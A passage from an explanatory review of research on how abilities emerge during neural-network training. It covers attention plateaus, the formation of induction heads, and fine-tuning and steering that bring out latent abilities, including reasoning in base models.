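Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay with a model simple enough to solve. Each example contains T random vectors of d numbers, and the correct output is W\*x, where x is the last vector and W\* is a fixed matrix. The model has to learn both W\* and which position to attend to. Let w measure how much of W\* it has learned, and let a be the lead of the correct position's attention score over the others. The correct position then receives the share

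α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−a))

of the attention. At the start, w and a are both 0 and α is 1/T, so the useful vector makes up only a small part of what the model sees. Early in training, w and a grow approximately at the rates

dw/dt = λ(1 + a) and da/dt = λw, where λ = 1/(T√d).

The second equation shows why attention starts late. While w is 0, attending to the right vector would not improve the output, so a does not grow. The solution is

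w = sinh(λt) and a = cosh(λt) − 1,

which is close to w = λt and a = (λt)²/2 at first. When λt is 0.1, w is about 0.1 and a is only 0.005. After that, each speeds up the other. Better attention makes W\* easier to learn, and a better estimate of W\* makes it more useful to attend to the right vector.

The time this takes is roughly proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations, the plateau grew in proportion to T^0.99 and d^0.49, almost exactly as predicted. If the relevant vector appeared B times, the plateau was about B times shorter, because the model's initial attention already gave it more weight.

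Attention can also look more sudden than the growth of the scores behind it. With 512 positions, the formula for α gives these shares:

| Lead of the correct position's score | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 7 | 68% |
| 9 | 94% |

This effect comes from the softmax function, which turns attention scores into shares. But softmax is not the only cause of abrupt learning. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found the same plateau and sudden drop in a transformer without softmax.

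The model had one layer and one attention head. It received 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It soon learned to copy the first number, but its other outputs mostly repeated one token. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell, yet the share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily. Over the whole run, that share rose from near 0 to about 0.8.

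Gopalani and Hu also changed the attention during training. Multiplying it by 10 at the correct positions shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. They also gave a new model the attention weights and embeddings of a trained one, and it learned the rest without a noticeable plateau. When they gave a new model only the trained MLP layer or embeddings, the plateau remained.

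These experiments show that attention was the slowest part to learn, but they do not show that the other parts were ready before it, because even when given the right attention patterns, the other layers still had to learn their task, though they did so quickly. The Pythia transfers involve no further training, so they are better evidence that the other parts already worked.

### The parts of an induction head

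An induction head depends on attention in two layers, and this makes the delay longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that reads N pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label of one of the items. They proved that its weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training. Three of these were enough to form an induction head:

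- γ makes the model output the label that the second layer retrieves.
- β makes the second layer attend to the label whose item matches the query.
- α makes the first layer connect each label to the item before it. (This α is a weight, not a share of attention.)

When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the model learned in almost the same way as with all 19.

γ, β and α always pass 1/2 in that order. At first, both layers average over the whole context. The correct label makes up about 1/N of that average, so learning to output it lowers the loss a little, and γ passes 1/2 after a time proportional to N. Attending to the correct label in the second layer then lowers the loss further, but the first layer still carries only about 1/N of each item to its label. Because of these two factors of 1/N, β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N² and takes a time proportional to N² to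 pass 1/2. Once β and γ have grown, attending correctly in the first layer lowers the loss much more, so α passes 1/2 soon after.

The total time is therefore proportional to the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the context makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, only the three parameters change, the inputs are orthogonal, and the query always matches the last pair. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar relationship in an ordinary two-layer transformer, where the time grew as the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25. In their runs, the attention patterns in both layers formed at about the same time, which may be compatible with α following soon after β.

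Attention in one layer may not be the only obstacle. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label images from two examples, while holding parts of its computation at their correct values. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern left the sudden drop in loss almost unchanged. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, so that the model only had to learn to copy it, the loss fell smoothly.

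Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three parts that each improve smoothly: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. The effects of these parts multiply, as in the account of component skills. More image classes slowed matching and more labels slowed copying. Either change delayed the jump, so copying can also be a bottleneck. The Pythia models had probably learned to copy earlier, which would explain why supplying attention patterns was enough for them.

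### Longer contexts in language-model training

These theories seem to predict that language models trained on longer texts would form induction heads much later. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a weaker and more complicated effect. They trained models on ordinary English text and varied the number of sequences per training step, B, and the length of each sequence, C. Induction heads began to form after approximately

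U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

steps. Doubling the length of the sequences reduces the number of steps by about a third but increases the number of tokens by about 30 per cent. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives roughly 400 steps. This fits Xu's observation of a weak preference for the correct token at step 512 in Pythia-1B.

Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference from the theory to the data. Longer sequences make the right position harder to find, but they also supply more tokens per step and contain more repeated pairs of words. In the artificial tasks, extra length mainly adds distractions. In their own experiments, text with more repeated pairs produced stronger induction heads, and text with too little repetition produced none.

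Model size made no significant difference to the timing, across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models acquire copying and other abilities earlier, but the two studies measure different events. Aoyama and colleagues look for when a head's attention to the right token starts to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues look for when the correct token becomes the model's top prediction. Small and large models could begin to form induction heads at the same time, but the small ones could take longer to strengthen them enough to determine the answer. However, the abilities also differ, and some need more than induction heads.

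### Whether slow growth during the plateau is strengthening

In Zucchet and colleagues' equations, the lead of the correct position's score starts growing as soon as training begins, and the model never suddenly gains a component. If any growth before the onset counts as strengthening, this is strengthening, but so is almost everything a network learns by small changes to its weights, and the distinction would no longer separate any real cases.

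It is more useful to ask whether the early pattern already performs part of its later function. In Gopalani and Hu's small model it does, at least for attention, because the share on the correct positions rose throughout the plateau. This evidence favours strengthening, although the loss alone would not reveal it. For Muşat and colleagues' induction head, the answer depends on which point in training is used for the comparison. Early in training, the first layer passes on a trace of each item only because it averages over everything that came before. It learns to prefer the right item later, after the other two parts have formed.

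The Pythia results are harder to classify. Baherwani and colleagues show heads whose attention looked nearly uniform before the jump, but readers cannot tell a share of 0.2 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent in a picture. Measuring the attention scores at every earlier checkpoint would show whether the correct position's score had been rising relative to the others. In the indirect-object task, the head whose attention moved from "John" to "Mary" looks more like a new connection, since it had previously attended more to the wrong name.

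The interventions also cannot show whether the model already had a weak preference for the correct positions, because imposing a later pattern or adding a bonus at those positions supplies information about where to attend in either case. A test for strengthening would multiply all of a head's existing scores by the same factor. If the correct position scores 1 higher than the other 511, which are all equal, multiplying the scores by seven raises its share of attention from 0.5 to 68 per cent. If the head has no such preference, the same change only exaggerates random differences.

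A growing lead could also serve as an early warning, because researchers could measure it well before the attention pattern became obvious. But they would have to know which heads and positions to watch, and Zucchet and colleagues point out that such progress measures can usually be derived only after the ability has emerged.

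## Drawing out an ability before the model shows it

A model may fail a task under normal prompts but succeed after a small intervention, such as a short round of fine-tuning or a change to its hidden states. Most of the machinery may have already existed, or the intervention may have supplied what was missing. The first explanation seems to fit the Pythia models that solved a task once Baherwani and colleagues gave them attention patterns from later in training.

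### Drawing out and teaching

Two models can both answer yes-or-no questions at chance even though one has the ability in an unused form and the other lacks it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell such cases apart by how much information fine-tuning writes into the weights. They add up the model's loss on each of n training examples just before it learns from that example. They then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on n new examples:

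EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ\*).

θ_{i−1} denotes the weights just before the model learns from example i, and L_test(θ\*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose both models start with a loss of 1 bit per question and reach 0.1 during training on 1,000 questions. One stays at 1 bit for 20 questions and then drops straight to 0.1, so it absorbs 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 questions and absorbs about 450 bits. These figures suggest that training drew out an ability the first model already had but taught it to the second.

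A small figure does not prove that the model already had the ability, because a new rule can be simple. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a single example removes many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Much of an early fall in loss can also come from learning the answer format. The measure depends on the training procedure and does not identify which components produce the ability.

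Training on unrelated tasks provides another check. If training on different questions in the same format raises accuracy just as much, the model was probably learning the format. If training on material that doesn't resemble the task improves performance on it, that material is very unlikely to have taught the task. Researchers can also try the same intervention on a much earlier checkpoint. If it works there too, the intervention is probably supplying the ability. They can also check whether the components that produce the ability after the intervention did the same job before it.

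### Image models that can combine colour and size

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles. The prompt specifies colour as amounts of red, green and blue, with values centred on (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) for red circles and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for blue ones.

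Under normal prompts, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others failed. Two interventions worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. One exaggerated the colour in the prompt, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The other changed the vector h that the network computes from the prompt:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large.

This strengthens the part of h that represents blue and weakens the part that represents large size, by amounts that α and β determine.

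Neither intervention gives the model an example of a small blue circle, so it still has to combine the two properties. Before about 6,000 steps, it could not do this with either method. The interventions therefore do not create the ability by themselves. This is good evidence that the models could draw small blue circles well before they did so in response to normal prompts.

Photographs of faces gave a similar result. The researchers left women with hats out of the training data, and normal prompts never produced any during 2 million training steps. Changing the model's internal vectors began to produce them after about 500,000 steps.

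The hidden ability also appeared suddenly. Before it did, a model asked for a small blue circle drew something closer to one of its training classes, such as a large blue circle. Park and colleagues suggest that the model then goes through a phase transition, unlike the small networks that learn modular addition, whose internal solution grows gradually. But an image counts as correct only if both colour and size are right, so the score can rise sharply even if accuracy on each improves slowly. For the exaggerated prompts, they also report the best result from five strengths, which can make the ability appear earlier than any single strength would. The two methods agree closely on the timing, as do different random seeds, and this is harder to explain as an artefact.

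To find out why normal prompts took longer, the researchers took the part of the final model that converts the prompt into h and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. For some seeds, this brought out the ability at about the same point in training as the other interventions did. In those runs, the rest of the network already had the ability, and the remaining delay came from connecting the prompt to it. For other seeds it did not work, perhaps because the inserted part did not fit the earlier network. The researchers did not trace the components that combine the properties, so it is still unknown what changed at 6,000 steps.

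### Fine-tuning models below the onset

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to predict abilities that only stronger models show. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and, like Du and colleagues, plotted accuracy against pretraining loss L. They described each curve as

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

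where B is the score before the onset, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how steeply accuracy then rises.

Fine-tuning on the task left the shape of the curve much the same but moved the onset to a higher loss, and so to weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. With D examples, the onset was close to

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Extrapolating down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and used the larger models to check the predictions:

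| Task | Predicted loss at onset | Actual loss at onset | Greatest lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The last column compares the compute used to train the first model past the onset with that used to train the strongest model needed for a successful prediction. A prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the actual loss, a generous margin. The researchers estimate that a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need roughly 325 billion parameters to reach a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. Predictions for some tasks failed when the researchers left out the smallest sets of fine-tuning data.

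Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Their results do narrow the possibilities. On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance even after fine-tuning on all the data, so fine-tuning relied on something that pretraining had not yet provided. The steady effect of more data also counts against the idea that fine-tuning only activates a complete ability, because a few examples should then be enough.

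The method of training mattered too. On MMLU, going from no examples to five in the prompt did not move the onset. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few extra vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But changing the weights did move it, even with only a rank-1 update, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to each adapted weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million. This result fits a weak or missing connection better than a whole missing circuit, although small changes to many matrices can add up to a new mechanism.

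On MMLU, the models may lack only symbol binding, the ability to match an answer to its letter. Fine-tuning the same checkpoints on easy multiple-choice questions would test this. If the onset on MMLU moved as far as before, the models must already have had enough knowledge to beat chance.

### Arithmetic training that improves another task

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* describes a model that improved at a task after training on unrelated data. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the model has to name what one of them contains. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82 per cent. The arithmetic training must therefore have improved something more general that the model already used.

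*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* traces the original model's ability to 72 attention heads. Some heads identify the relevant object's position in the text and pass that position to the end of the prompt, where other heads use it to find and copy the object. With only these 72 heads active, the arithmetic models scored 72 and 73 per cent, more than the whole original model. Random sets of 72 heads scored about 1 per cent at most.

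A new search in the arithmetic models found larger circuits, with 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original heads. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened one mechanism according to the algorithm rule for comparing circuits, although part of that mechanism was new according to the component rule.

### Activations from prompts with more examples

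Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so any ability they bring out must rely on machinery the model already has. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied this with three-word patterns made from unrelated words. In the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model sees some complete patterns, then the first two words of a new one, and has to supply the third. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed the ABA rule 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten.

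Earlier work had traced the task to three groups of attention heads. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the word that fills it. Wessel found mostly the same leading heads in Gemma with one example as with ten, but some had up to eight times the effect with ten.

To test whether the circuit worked with one example, Wessel copied these heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt. Both prompts ended with the same example and the same two words to complete. These are Gemma's results on the ABA rule:

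| Outputs copied into the one-example prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| All three groups | 88% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% |
| Induction heads only | 71% |
| Induction heads only, from a prompt with different words | 54% |
| The same number of heads outside the circuit | 9% |

The 88 per cent overstates how much the model could do by itself. The retrieval heads' outputs can contain the answer word, and copying those outputs alone gave 67 per cent. Wessel argues that simply inserting the answer would have produced the full 99 per cent, but inserting it through a few heads might not always work. The test with different words is better evidence because its prompt does not contain the answer. Accuracy still rose from 17 to 54 per cent, so the later heads could apply a rule they received in abstract form. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the induction heads' outputs raised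 accuracy to 83 per cent whether or not the words matched.

Copying the induction and retrieval heads' outputs also raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent when the prompt contained no examples. A prompt without examples does not show which rule applies, so the original low accuracy was not a failure to reason. The copied outputs supplied the rule, and the same two words produced a different answer when the outputs came from an ABB prompt.

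Wessel reached 86 per cent accuracy without examples by adding a function vector, computed from the relevant heads' outputs on ten-example prompts and scaled to 25 times its normal size. At normal size, the vector gave only 2 per cent. A random vector of the same size as the scaled one had no such effect. Removing the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 13 per cent, so the vector worked through the existing circuit.

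These experiments used fully trained models, in which accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, not with further training. They show that a circuit can work while accuracy is low, but they don't show when the circuit formed. Repeating them on early checkpoints could show whether the later heads can already apply a rule at a stage of training when no number of examples brings out the ability.

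### Steering base models towards reasoning

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, often checking their work or switching approaches. Developers can train one by starting with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They can also use distillation, which means fine-tuning the base model on solutions written by another reasoning model.

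*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) showed that certain directions in the hidden states control such behaviour in two distilled models. Adding them made the models change course or express uncertainty more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, then tested whether steering could make base models reason:

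1. They used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, each with a function such as checking a result.
2. For each category, they trained a vector to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. They let the base model write a solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they added the vector for the category that its hidden state indicated.

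On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this closed much more of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning:

| Training of the reasoning model | Parameters | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 billion | 27% | 36% | 37% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 39% | 55% | 59% | 83% |
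| Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 64% | 76% | 88% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| Distillation | 1.5 billion | 67% | 68% | 93% | 6% |
| Distillation | 8 billion | 32% | 33% | 94% | 1% |
| Distillation | 14 billion | 63% | 70% | 97% | 18% |
| Distillation | 32 billion | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and roughly 10 per cent for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

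The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most convincing because both reasoning models started from the same base model. Steering improved that base model by 21 percentage points with the vectors for reinforcement learning and by 5 with those for distillation. The controls also suggest that the vectors matter. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing categories at random closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap, against about 77 per cent for the full method, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the results for distillation may instead be poor because the training failed to find good vectors.

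The steered base model relies on the reasoning model, which reads every token, decides where to intervene and chooses the category. The same few vectors serve every problem, which is a reason to doubt that they give the base model the answers. Venhoff and colleagues also argue that the steering cannot dictate answers because they steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning. That argument is weaker, since 25 choices among 15 categories can carry almost 100 bits of information and a three-digit answer needs only about 10.

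Even with this help, steering did not close 40 to 50 per cent of the gap on MATH500 for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The base models could already solve between a quarter and two thirds of the problems, so the experiment, like the work on boxes, shows how training improves an ability that has already emerged.

### Old directions and new heads

Distillation also builds on what is already in the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in a distilled version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A model backtracks when it abandons one approach for another. They ran the distilled model's solutions through the original base model and averaged the base model's hidden states over the tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each change of approach. Subtracting the overall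 average gave a direction associated with the lead-up to backtracking.

Adding this direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither this direction nor a similar one taken from the distilled model had that effect when added to the base model. The direction seems to represent something more abstract that only the distilled model uses to trigger backtracking, since it did not simply raise the score of "wait". This closely resembles the case where old components are connected in a new way. The base models may lack the later part of the mechanism, which could also help explain why steering them did so little for distillation.

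Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and the direction was often active when the model did not backtrack. Random noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat, though less than the direction did. The direction is therefore at most one part of the mechanism.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the strongest claim that training for reasoning creates new components, in *Thinking Sparks!*. They extracted circuits from models before and after such training and looked for attention heads that appeared only afterwards. Distillation and other fine-tuning on written solutions added many heads to the circuits, and most of them stayed. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps.

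Reinforcement learning added far fewer heads. Park, Jeong and Kang used group relative policy optimisation, which compares several of a model's answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few remained at the end. They conclude that this training mostly adjusts existing pathways, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' distinction between the two methods.

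Removing the new heads gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 30 to 26.6 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent on the 2025 problems. Each set has only 30 problems, so the model solved one fewer in the first and three fewer in the second. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 40 to 53.3 per cent. Removing about ten new heads from the fine-tuned Qwen model brought many scores close to zero. But removing heads associated with trivia questions did the same to the smaller distilled model, so a drop this large isn't necessarily specific to reasoning.

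Whether the heads were new is also uncertain. Park, Jeong and Kang kept only the highest-scoring connections, so a head with a weak effect before training would count as absent. They also extracted the base model's circuit from its usual openings, such as "To determine", and the reasoning model's circuit from openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the difference between the circuits could therefore reflect the style of the text.
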